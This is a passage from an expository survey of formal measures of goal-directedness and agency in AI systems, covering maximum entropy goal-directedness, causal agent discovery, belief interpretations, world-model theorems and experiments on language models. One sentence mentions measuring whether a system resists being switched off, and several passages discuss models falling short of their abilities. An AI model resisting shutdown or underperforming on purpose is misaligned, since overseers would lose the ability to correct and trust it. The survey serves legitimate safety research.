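MacDermott and colleagues let the observer choose target variables that exclude the system's own actions. As an alternative, they mention penalising complicated utility functions, which is close to what Orseau and colleagues do.

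The exclusion matters for language models, whose actions are the pieces of text they write. MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very insightful. To see why, suppose a model writes 100 tokens (words or parts of words), choosing each from a list of 50,000, and always gives the same reply to a certain prompt. A utility function that gives 1 to that reply and 0 to all others predicts it perfectly. The model's MEG is then the maximum, 100 × ln 50,000, or about 1,082 nats, which is the same score that a program that writes "the" a hundred times gets.

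Most language models choose their tokens partly at random, but some utility function still fits them exactly. Let the utility of each reply be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. With β = 1, the maximum entropy policy for this utility function is the model itself, so the score is 1,082 minus the entropy of the model's replies. This score measures only how predictable the text is. To find evidence of a goal, an observer would need a target that the text can influence, such as whether the reader buys something.

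Excluding actions isn't always enough, because a target may record them. On a dry floor, you can tell which way a mouse moved from the square where it ends up. A wind-up mouse that can only roll to the right therefore gets the full 0.69 nats for wanting to be on the right. Kenton and colleagues' test would exclude the wind-up mouse, since it would roll the same way whatever the effect.

### What the modeller still has to choose

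Orseau and colleagues say that whether to classify something as an agent is "observer-relative", because it depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently the observer can use each kind of explanation. For some objects this hardly matters. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so nearly everyone will do better with Newton's laws. The choice is closer for a thermostat, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as short as "keep the temperature close to the setting". A small difference in priors can then determine whether an observer classifies the thermostat as an agent.

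More evidence doesn't necessarily settle such a disagreement. Observers who use Solomonoff's prior soon make nearly the same predictions, even if they began with different programming languages. But if the best device description and the best agent description predict the same behaviour, watching for longer doesn't change the odds between them. For example, an observer whose language has a built-in planner can briefly describe a go program as a device consisting of the planner and the goal of winning, while another observer describes it as an agent with the same goal. They agree on the goal but disagree about whether to call the program an agent.

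The answer also depends on the observer's computing power. A speed prior gives less weight to slow devices. If an observer with a computer a thousand times faster divides this penalty by a thousand, the odds shift towards devices by the same factor. That would slightly outweigh the evidence from the straight run to the magenta balloon, which favoured an agent by 940 to 1. Orseau and colleagues suggest that a prior could explicitly depend on the observer's computational limits and background knowledge.

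For Kenton and colleagues, the answer depends on which variables the modeller includes. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* quotes their acknowledgement that discovering an agent is relative to "a choice of variables that appear in our causal model". In the example of the mouse on ice, suppose the modeller leaves out whether the mouse gets the cheese. The mouse still changes its decision rule when the ice changes. The mouse's position no longer affects anything else in the graph, so there is nothing to cut, and the arrow from the ice to the decision rule counts as terminal. Algorithm 2 then treats this position as something the mouse wants for its own sake. More generally, when a modeller leaves out a utility, the algorithm can label the variables that feed into it as utilities instead.

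How coarsely the modeller describes the behaviour can matter even more. If the decision variable records only whether the mouse moves, and the mouse always moves, the algorithm detects no response to the ice or the cheese and so finds no agent.

The modeller also has to decide where the system ends. Kenton and colleagues ask what would happen if someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room. An existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat on its own is not an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same is true of most networks trained by reinforcement learning, which would change their policy only if someone retrained them.

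MacDermott and colleagues warn that the MEG score may change with how finely the observer records the targets or the decisions. Suppose a mouse in an open field always reaches the cheese. If the observer records only whether it sets off to the left or the right, its MEG is ln 2, or 0.69. If the observer records its heading to the nearest degree, and only 10 of the 360 headings lead to the cheese, its MEG is ln 36, or 3.58. The mouse behaves the same way, but its score is higher because a random choice among 360 headings would succeed much less often than a random choice between two sides.

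### What does a machine believe?

None of the three definitions deals much with beliefs. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) gives a condition for consistently treating a machine's internal states as beliefs. An observer supplies a model of how something hidden produces the machine's inputs, and an *interpretation map* that assigns each internal state a set of probabilities about the hidden thing. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the new state's probabilities are the ones Bayes' rule would give.

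One of their examples is a machine that receives two kinds of input, which we can call heads and tails, and stores the number of heads minus the number of tails. An observer can interpret it as working out which of two biased coins is producing its inputs. Suppose one coin lands heads two-thirds of the time and the other one-third of the time, and a stored value of 0 means that both coins are equally likely. Each head doubles the odds of the first coin and each tail halves them. A stored value of 1 then means a probability of 2/3 for the first coin, and 2 means 4/5.

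But one coin could also land heads three-quarters of the time and the other one-quarter. Each head would then triple the odds, so the number 1 would mean 3/4 and the number 2 would mean 9/10. This interpretation of the same machine is just as consistent. Virgo and colleagues say that nobody can choose between such interpretations by examining the machine's internal dynamics alone. A later paper, *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), says that the choice of map "belongs to the observer and not to the system itself."

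Some interpretations are still inconsistent. Suppose the observer claims that the machine is comparing the two-thirds coin with a fair one. A head followed by a tail is slightly better evidence for the fair coin, by 9 to 8, so the probabilities should change. But the machine has returned to the number it started from, so the interpretation is inconsistent unless the machine is already certain which coin it is.

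Some machines have only trivial interpretations, in which every state represents the same belief. Virgo and colleagues prove that this happens if a machine with discrete states can move from any state to any other on any input. The result holds however unlikely some of those moves are, which makes the test fragile. If the counting machine had even a one-in-a-billion chance of a fault that could take it to any number, all its nontrivial interpretations would become inconsistent, although it would behave almost as before. A practical test would have to tolerate small errors, and someone would have to decide how large an error to allow.

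Virgo and colleagues leave open the possibility that a machine's wider context could favour one interpretation, for example if its designer intended that interpretation or evolution selected for it. Biehl and Virgo later extended the approach to systems that act on their beliefs, in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. McGregor and colleagues, who consider only external behaviour, admit that their framework shows which goals and beliefs are permissible but not which are better or more natural. They call this a crucial missing component, because Dennett's idea was that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect the answer lies in limits on what a system can remember or compute.

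### Is agency always relative to a frame?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* makes the most general argument. It starts from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. For each of these four properties, it argues that an observer must make an arbitrary choice before judging whether a system has it. A reference frame consists of these four choices.

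The paper illustrates the boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. A stick in a person's hand may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. This is true, but "the person" and "the person with the stick" are different systems, so unsurprisingly they can have different properties. The paper acknowledges that readers may see the boundary as a special case, and also rests its argument on the other properties.

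The argument that a system's goals depend on who is looking relies on the triviality problem, which is that some goal can be found to fit any behaviour. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees seems to have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a reward of zero for everything is consistent with whatever a system does. But a goal can be consistent with behaviour without helping anyone predict it. The zero reward is no help in predicting behaviour, and its MEG is zero for every system. We can predict the broken thermostat's output from the goal of 20 degrees, but we can predict it equally well from "it always outputs 20", which is just as short. If someone rewired the heating so that this output made the room 25 degrees, the thermostat would still output 20 instead of adapting to keep the room at 20 degrees.

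The argument about adaptation concerns a policy that always gives the same response to the same input. It adapts in the sense that its output changes with the input, but not in the sense that its rule changes. Kenton and colleagues remove this ambiguity by specifying that the rule has to change, so observers who accept that specification will agree that this policy doesn't adapt.

As for the source of action, two plausible choices of causal variables can, according to the paper, give opposite answers about whether an agent is present. The paper has no worked example, but the thermostat with its designers and the thermostat without them get opposite answers, each correct for the system it describes.

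The paper therefore makes a good case that nobody can measure agency without choosing a frame, but it does not show that the choice is arbitrary. It offers no formal definition of a frame and no proof, and describes its argument as purely philosophical. It leaves open how to choose a frame, but suggests that predictive or explanatory power might serve as a principle, and if that worked, the choice wouldn't be arbitrary.

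### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* concludes that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, partly because nobody can say exactly what a goal is. If a mouse goes to the cheese, for example, does it want this piece or any piece? Would it still go if it could eat the cheese only later, or if the cheese were in another grid? Would legally owning the cheese be enough to meet its goal?

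An experimenter could answer all of these questions except the last, which makes little sense for a mouse. They could swap the cheese for a different kind, or delay the meal, and see what the mouse does. Any finite set of experiments will leave some descriptions that agree on everything tested but disagree elsewhere, as in every science. The difficulty is greater for an observer who can't intervene, or who has no idea which differences might matter.

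The paper also argues that looking inside a system won't help, because systems can pursue the same goal through very different internal arrangements. It supports this with an experiment on up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two classification tasks. Other classifiers, given the networks' raw weights, did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned. The paper takes this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly. The evidence is weak, since anyone could find out which task a network had learned by running it on examples of both. So the information was in the weights, and these particular classifiers failed to extract it. Sorting points into two groups is also a poor stand-in for pursuing a goal.

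Its main philosophical argument is better. MacDermott and colleagues justify their measure with Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. On that view, several attributions can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. A score therefore describes how well a model fits a system and should not be treated as the discovery of a goal inside it. MacDermott and colleagues partly agree, since they describe MEG as measuring the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides.

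But the paper goes too far when it adds that if we look for intentional behaviour, "we will of course find instances of it." A mouse that moves at random has an MEG of zero for getting the cheese, and no utility function over whether it gets the cheese will raise that score.

The paper accepts that these measures may be useful tools, provided that users state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. But it favours watching AI systems in realistic simulations and looking for features such as persistence. This approach has the same difficulty, because an observer still has to say what the system is persisting in.

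### Patterns that are really there

Dennett had already answered the objection that attributing goals is merely a matter of interpretation. In his essay *Real Patterns*, he argues that a pattern can be real even though we identify it by how much it helps us predict things.

The mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time shows how this can be so. Suppose two people predict its moves over 100 runs. One assumes that its goal is to get the cheese, and the other guesses at random. If the mouse reaches the cheese in 80 of the runs, the first person's predictions give the actual record a probability about 230 million times higher than the second person's do. A third person who dislikes talk of goals would calculate the same ratio.

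This answers the claim that goals exist only in the observer's mind. It doesn't guarantee one best description, because a record may contain several useful patterns, and an observer may need a different one for each purpose.

### When relativity does harm

It is sometimes harmless for an answer to depend on the frame of reference. A passenger sitting on a train has a velocity of zero relative to the carriage and perhaps 100 kilometres per hour relative to the track. Once someone names the frame, everyone who measures carefully gets the same answer, and a simple rule converts one answer into the other. This dependence is a problem when the answers conflict and there is no principled way to choose between frames.

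All three definitions pass the first part of this comparison, since two people who agree on the priors, the causal variables or the targets will calculate the same result, apart from estimation errors. Converting between frames is harder. MacDermott and colleagues' theorem about the door and the cheese allows a limited conversion by guaranteeing that one score is at least as high as the other. Jørgensen and colleagues show when a simple causal model faithfully represents a more detailed one. But no general rule converts a score for one target into a score for another.

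Choosing a frame by predictive power, as *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* suggests, doesn't work without some further restriction. The targets that give the highest MEG are the system's own actions, so this rule brings back the triviality problem. An observer could penalise detailed targets, but would then need a prior to set the size of the penalty. Interventions can eliminate some frames, but they can't rule out the one in which a clock behaves as if it wanted to tick, because the clock keeps ticking whatever its ticks cause.

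The mathematical results prove the harmful kind of relativity in two limited cases. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer who asks only whether a policy is optimal for some goal and some beliefs cannot tell agents from clocks. Virgo and colleagues show that a machine's internal dynamics can be consistent with several incompatible interpretations of its beliefs and provide no basis for choosing between them. Neither result covers an observer who also uses prior weights, interventions or knowledge of how the system came about.

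A particular purpose can often settle the choice. Someone worried that a system will resist being switched off has a good reason to make "the system is still running" the target and to include the off switch among the causal variables. With a different target, they would be answering a different question. Someone counting the agents in a large collection of systems has no such guide, and the count may depend on where they draw each system's boundaries.

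## What have these measures shown on trained systems?

Nobody appears to have applied any of the three definitions to a language model. Researchers have tried the Bayesian test only on example paths in small grids, and MacDermott and colleagues computed MEG only for CliffWorld policies. No one seems to have run Kenton and colleagues' discovery algorithms on any trained network. The experiments on trained systems use measures that resemble these definitions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, Arghal, Chen and colleagues had a language model move through small grids. It usually reached the goal in its instructions, but it also picked up keys it had no use for.

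### Policies that suit many rewards

The measure closest to the Bayesian test is older. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera start from the idea that a goal-directed policy should be near-optimal for many possible reward functions. They compare three ways of generating a policy:

- *Uniform policy sampling* picks a random action for every state.
- *Uniform reward sampling* gives every state or transition a random reward, then finds a near-optimal policy for those rewards.
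- *Uniform sparsity sampling* gives random rewards to only some states or transitions and almost nothing to the rest, then finds a near-optimal policy.

A policy for sparse rewards should be far-sighted, because it may have to take many steps before it earns anything.

A policy's score is the probability that it is optimal for a random reward function, divided by its probability when actions are picked at random. Suppose a world has two rooms, and at each step the system can stay or switch rooms. There are four policies, so picking actions at random gives each a probability of 1/4. If each room has a random reward, the best policy is to go to the better room and stay there. Each room has a 1/2 chance of being the better one, so the policy for each room scores (1/2)/(1/4) = 2. Always staying in the starting room scores 0, because it is optimal only if the two rewards are exactly equal. The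 brick's made-to-order reward function still exists here, but random sampling almost never produces it.

This ratio works like Orseau and colleagues' odds, with random policies in place of devices. Random policies are a weaker alternative because uniform sampling gives a simple habit no more weight than any other list of actions, while a device can reuse one reflex in many places.

Nobody can go through every reward function, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio with a classifier. They train it on equal numbers of policies from two methods, and it outputs the probability p that a policy came from the more goal-directed method. The score is p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

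The first test used 10,000 small random worlds, each with ten states and four actions, where the system could always stay put. The best sign that a policy was built for some reward was that it rarely stayed put, followed by its passing through states with many exits. Both results agree with earlier theoretical work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who found that optimal policies tend to keep their options open. But the classifiers couldn't distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones, although sparsity was supposed to be the sign of a far-sighted goal. The method also worked poorly in less regular worlds, where 10,000 random reward functions had almost as many different best policies, which would give every policy a score of about 1.

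The next test used Taxi, a simple game in which a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination. Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies with rewards on only 1 per cent of states and 50 with rewards on all of them. Classifiers learned to separate these two groups but gave puzzling results on other policies:

- Policies trained on the game's own reward, which pays well only at the end of a trip, looked like policies for dense rewards.
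- Adding a tree search, a common example of what a learned optimizer might do internally, didn't raise the rating.
- When the researchers changed 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the rating stayed about the same.

The last result is the most damaging because a taxi driving in circles should look less goal-directed than one that delivers its passenger. Xu and Rivera themselves call the Taxi results inconclusive.

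The comparison for language models was looser. Researchers fine-tuned (trained further) LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, on maths problems. In one version the loss counted every token of a text, and in others it counted only one or ten random tokens. A classifier learned to tell these versions apart by their internal activations. On models fine-tuned with a different set of maths problems, it still ranked the one-token version highest for sparsity, followed by the ten-token version and then the all-token version.

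This experiment is weak evidence about goals. The classifier reads activations, so it isn't an outside measure, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* classes it as a mechanistic approach for that reason. The analogy with sparse rewards is also poor, because the loss on one random token is, on average, the same as the loss on all of them. Every version therefore trains the model towards the same predictions, and the classifier may have detected only how noisy the training was.

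Xu and Rivera speculate that ordinary pre-training, which gives a language model feedback on every token, could produce a capable system that isn't goal-directed. They would like developers to include goal-directedness in safety tests of powerful models, but say this needs substantial research first.

### Ability and effort

A system may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and score it as

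GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (predicted performance − random performance)

The predicted performance is what the model would achieve if it made full use of the abilities it showed on smaller tasks.

The models worked in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks. In the Information Gathering task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. If the blocks are 7, 8 and 9 centimetres high and the model takes one reading of each, the 7 and 8 centimetre blocks appear in the wrong order about 17 per cent of the time. With ten readings of each, the error rate falls below 1 per cent.

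The researchers first have the model estimate the height of one block and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. The average tower height over 10,000 simulations is the predicted performance. For the three blocks above, a random pair makes a tower of 16 centimetres on average. If the simulation predicts 16.8 and the model's towers average 16.4, the model gains 0.4 centimetres over random choice instead of the predicted 0.8, so its score is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

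The other three tasks work the same way with more subtasks. In Cognitive Effort, the model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible. The subtasks test whether it can think of the possible arrangements, work out their heights and pick the best. In Plan and Execute, the model must also build the towers, while one action in five goes wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt. The Combined task adds noisy measurement to Plan and Execute.

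Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most did worse than their abilities predicted, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, and their shortfall was small enough that it might not be real. Several models got full marks on Cognitive Effort.

The most common failure was measuring too little. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and started building without taking them. All eight models took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task.

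Taking fewer readings can also be sensible. In another run, the same model measured four blocks once each, took three more readings of the two that seemed tallest, and built the best possible tower. It had no reason to measure the short blocks again. Taking fewer readings doesn't lower the score, which depends on the height of the tower.

Some of the results suggest that the score measures something other than ability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built a specified pair of towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models in Plan and Execute. This lowered their scores. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Long conversations don't fully explain the shortfall, since the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation.

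Encouragement had a modest effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash in Information Gathering, the only model and task the researchers tried it with. The model built taller towers when told to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter. According to the paper, the encouraged model was still far from its predicted performance. This is hard to reconcile with the main results, where the same model scored close to the maximum on that task.

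None of the three definitions is tested here. The score resembles MEG for a known goal, since both compare a system's performance with chance, but MEG doesn't correct for ability. Suppose two models build towers that average 16.4 centimetres. The first can measure well enough to average 16.8, while the second can't do better than 16.4. The first scores 0.5 and the second scores 1, but their MEG is the same if we treat the choice of blocks as the only decision.

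The correction works only if models use their full ability on the small tasks. A model that doesn't will seem less able than it is, which lowers its predicted performance and raises its score. Models must also understand how the small tasks fit together. Everitt and colleagues found that they nearly always did, but in three of the four tasks they needed a hint in the prompt that their first arrangement might not be the best.

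Even a perfect score would not be evidence that a model has a goal of its own, because the goal came from the prompt. A model that works hard to build a tower might work just as hard at the opposite task if asked. A low score is ambiguous too, because another goal may be competing with the instructed one. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would discourage the models from measuring a block ten times.

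The scores also may not hold for current models, which are more capable than these eight. The study left out models that reason at length before answering, because those models often made up the environment's replies. Greater ability wouldn't automatically raise the score, since it also raises the predicted performance.

### A language model in a grid

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model saw a complete map of each grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a marked goal. It chose a best move 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids (7 by 7) and 79 per cent of the time on the largest (15 by 15). Obstacles lowered this rate more than grid size did. The model always chose a best move on open grids, but did so only 67 per cent of the time on the most maze-like ones.

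They did not compute MEG, although they had a known goal and a simulator. They also did not correct their accuracy figures for chance. On an open grid, two of the four moves are often equally good, so a random walker would make a best move up to half the time. The 100 per cent accuracy on open grids is still far above that.

The researchers then changed the grids without making them harder, by reflecting, rotating and transposing them and by swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference. This rules out a fixed habit like that of Langosco and colleagues' maze network, which kept going to the top right corner after the cheese had moved. The test is weaker than Kenton and colleagues' because every move still had its normal effect. A test closer to theirs would swap the effects of "left" and "right", tell the model, and check whether it compensated.

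The grids with keys were more revealing. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of these runs, compared with 76 per cent on the same grids without a key, though a gap this small could be due to chance.

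The detours are better evidence than the model's success that it has a tendency of its own, because the task didn't reward collecting useless keys. But they aren't strong evidence of a goal, because a habit of moving towards keys would explain them as well as a desire for keys would. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

They also tried to allow for false beliefs, which none of the three definitions handles well. They trained a classifier to decode the model's picture of the grid from its activations, then checked its moves against that picture. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. This suggests that many errors came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. However, some wrong moves would also be right on an arbitrary wrong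 map, just by chance. Because this test uses the model's activations, it supplements an outside measure but isn't one itself.

### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) comes closer to testing whether language models have goals of their own. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. Each model did the same task under two prompts that differed only in the stated consequence of success, such as saving lives in one country or another. Judges who didn't know the consequences compared the two results. If a model's preferences act as incentives, it should do better work for the outcome it prefers. The paper reports a gap between the models' preferences and their behaviour.

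This resembles Kenton and colleagues' test because the experimenter changes what an action achieves and looks for a change in behaviour. It doesn't apply their definition, since there is no causal graph and the consequences exist only in the prompt. A model's behaviour might stay the same because it has no preference about the outcome, because it doesn't treat the claim that an essay will save anyone as true, or because it already writes as well as it can.

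A positive result would also be ambiguous. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) warns that language models learn to mimic people, so text that seems goal-directed shouldn't count as evidence that the model has a goal. People often write better for a cause they believe in, and a model could reproduce that pattern without caring about the cause. A definition based on behaviour and causal response would count the imitation as goal-directed if it persisted in every relevant situation. But each of these studies covers only a few tasks, and a different prompt might lead the model to imitate someone else.

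## Can behaviour reveal whether a system searches internally?

Two systems can make the same move in every situation even though only one of them searches. Suppose a programmer uses a planner to find the best move towards the red balloon from every square of a grid, stores the moves in a table, and deletes the planner. A triangle that looks up its moves in this table makes the same moves as a triangle that runs the planner. Orseau and colleagues' formulas give both triangles the same probability of being an agent, and both have the same MEG for reaching the balloon, because these calculations use only the moves.

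In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used a much larger table to argue that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. His imaginary machine stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the one so far and prints its next line. It could chat convincingly for an hour without working anything out, because the people who wrote the conversations did the thinking in advance.

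A system can also search internally without any sign of it in its behaviour. Suppose a program searches thousands of continuations from a chess position for the best move, then deletes the answer before anyone sees it. It meets the internal-search definition, but its MEG is zero because it influences nothing an observer could measure. MacDermott and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem, in which a system strongly pursues something the observer didn't think to measure and gets a misleadingly low score.

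### Skill without a visible search

AlphaGo's policy network is a less artificial example than Block's machine. It plays go well without a tree search and is simplest to describe by its goal. Orseau and colleagues call it "entirely reactive", but that describes only how engineers use it, with no outside program trying out moves. The network's own layers might still do something similar, and Orseau and colleagues did not examine them.

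The same uncertainty applies to a chess network in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), by Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The strongest chess engines combine a search with a network that estimates how good each position is. Ruoss and colleagues instead trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to play without an external search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the result as grandmaster-level play, achieved by distilling a search-based algorithm into the network. The planning is "amortized" because a search supplied the training examples, so no external search has to run during the game.

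In his essay *Feedback is central to agency*, Alex Flint compares three ways to build a self-driving car. The first car follows a memorised list of turns and doesn't adapt to anything. The second moves left whenever another vehicle gets too close on the right, so it adapts to traffic without planning. The third simulates many plans for the next few seconds and follows the best one. A tree resembles the second car more than the third. If something blocks the light on one side, the tree grows less there. It replaces lost limbs, and its roots change course when the water moves. As far as anyone knows, the tree does all this without any internal search, and Flint thinks no machine yet matches its robustness.

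Trees are also a difficult case for Kenton and colleagues' definition. When a tree responds to shade, it applies its existing rule to a new input. To test whether the rule adapts, an experimenter would have to change the effect of growth, for example by making growth towards the light bring less light. A single tree would probably keep growing towards the light, though its species might evolve a different rule over many generations. Like a thermostat, the tree may therefore count as an agent only together with the process that produced it.

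### What a robust agent must know

Although behaviour can't reveal a search, it can reveal other facts about what is inside a system, provided that the system does well in enough different situations. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that copes with enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. A causal model consists of a causal graph together with the probabilities that govern each variable. Their theorem makes four main assumptions:

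- The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. Diagnosing a patient qualifies, but walking through a maze doesn't.
- No single policy is best for every way the environment might behave.
- The agent chooses an optimal policy after any *local intervention*, which changes a variable by a rule that ignores all the other variables, such as fixing its value or reversing it. The agent must also do so when chance decides which of several interventions takes place.
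- The observer knows which variables exist and what the agent's utility function is.

The agent may know which change has occurred. This makes its task easier, so the result also covers agents that cope without being told.

The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent switches answers. Suppose an AI has to say whether a simulated patient has an infection, and scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Unvaccinated patients have the infection with probability 0.8, but the observer doesn't know this. The observer tells the AI that the patient is unvaccinated and that, with probability 1 − q, someone has also cured any infection. The probability of infection is now 0.8q. An optimal AI answers "infected" when this is above one half and "not infected" when it is below, so it switches at q = 0.625. The observer sees only the switch, but can calculate from it that the unknown probability is 0.5/0.625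 = 0.8.

The observer then repeats the experiment with vaccinated patients. Suppose their probability of infection is 0.1. The AI starts by answering "not infected", so this time the observer mixes in patients who certainly have the infection. The AI switches at about q = 0.56, from which the observer calculates the probability of 0.1. Because the two probabilities differ, vaccination must affect infection. The full proof starts with the variables that directly determine the utility and works backwards through their causes in the same way.

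The theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions need finely balanced probabilities. For example, one variable might change the spread of another but not its average, when only the average matters to the agent. If the agent isn't optimal, the observer gets an approximate model, which may leave out weak causal links. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to decisions that do affect the environment, but they don't prove it.

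This result is closely related to Kenton and colleagues' definition, which Richens and Everitt cite. If a system adapts its policy well enough and to enough changes, it must have the knowledge that adapting requires. But if it adapts only through retraining, that knowledge could come from the new training data instead of the system itself. Richens and Everitt therefore focus on agents that adapt without retraining.

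### Reading a model out of a policy

A second theorem covers agents that act over many steps. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal's depth is the number of steps in it. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, and that the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent's policy is deterministic and that, for every goal of depth up to n, it succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

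The observer can then estimate the probability P of any transition, meaning that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if P is 0.7, δ is 0.1 and n is 51, the estimate is within about 0.10 of the truth. If n is 5,001, it is within about 0.01. An agent that often fails can therefore reveal an accurate model, as long as it pursues long enough goals.

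The proof again relies on a switch, which the icy floor from earlier can illustrate. An agent that tries to go right ends up on the right with probability 0.75, but the observer doesn't know this probability. The observer sets a goal that the agent can achieve in either of two ways, by ending up on the right at most r times in ten attempts or more than r times. A good agent pursues whichever is more likely, and Richens and colleagues show how to read this choice off its policy. When r is 7, "more than 7" has a probability of 0.53, so the agent pursues that. When r is 8, "more than 8" has a probability of 0.24, so the agent switches to "at most 8". From this switch, the observer can calculate that the unknown probability is between about 0.74 and 0.84. With a hundred attempts, the range would be about 0.01 wide.

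The theorem doesn't cover environments that the agent can observe only partly. Richens and colleagues also prove that one can recover nothing about the transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for the immediate result of its next action. Agents that make mistakes or have limited horizons may also contain little information about rare transitions.

The theorem assumes that an agent is reliably good at every goal. Few real agents are, but it may still be possible to recover transition probabilities from their behaviour. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for them. A simpler version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *World Models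 in Pieces* (2026) weakens the theorem's assumption and seeks guarantees for individual transitions, based on how well the agent handles goals that involve each one.

The procedure could also reveal an agent's false beliefs. If the agent does well according to its own model of the world, rather than in reality, the procedure recovers that model. An observer who can set the agent's goals could then find out what it believes without access to its weights.

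### Why a model is not a search

The agent may not use the recovered model to choose its actions. Richens and colleagues state that their proof shows a model is encoded in the agent's policy, but does not show that the agent uses it for planning. "Encoded" means that someone who can query the policy can calculate the transition probabilities.

A lookup table meets this condition too. A table that gives the best move for every goal, state and stage of progress towards the goal satisfies the theorem's assumptions, so an observer could work out from its entries how likely the agent is to slip on the ice. But the table never uses that probability or compares two plans. The theorem holds for the table because whoever filled it in needed to know about the ice.

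Richens and Everitt also prove that a causal model is enough to work out good policies after a change, which is the converse of their main result. A system that contains such a model therefore has the information a search would need, but the internal-search definition also requires the system to carry out the search.

### Do limits on size or time close the gap?

Real systems can't contain very large tables. Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess engines, uses a network with 109 million weights. If each weight stored 32 bits of a table, and each move took 5 bits, the network could store moves for about 700 million positions. Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ legal positions. A network of this size that plays well in unfamiliar positions must therefore be doing something other than looking up moves in a table.

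A limit on size rules out a lookup table like Block's machine, but a chess network within that limit could still play well without searching. It might learn thousands of rules of thumb, such as recognising from the layout of the pieces that a knight can attack two of them at once. Such rules take up far less space than a table and apply to positions the network has never seen.

Time limits also make search harder. A network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of calculation before each move, so it can't examine a large tree of possibilities. Orseau and colleagues' speed prior also gives less weight to slow searches.

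A network that solves many hard problems may not be searching internally. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make a level impossible. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so a fast method for solving every level of every size would also give fast methods for many other problems that most experts think have none. But that result is little evidence that a network searches if it plays only on 8 by 8 boards and sometimes fails, because it could rely on rules that work for most of the levels it meets.

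The calculation may also have happened earlier. Like Ruoss and colleagues' network, Leela's network learned from the results of a search, because it was trained to match the moves that a tree search examined most often. Good moves are therefore evidence of a search, but it may have taken place during training or in the program that produced the training data.

### Looking ahead in chess

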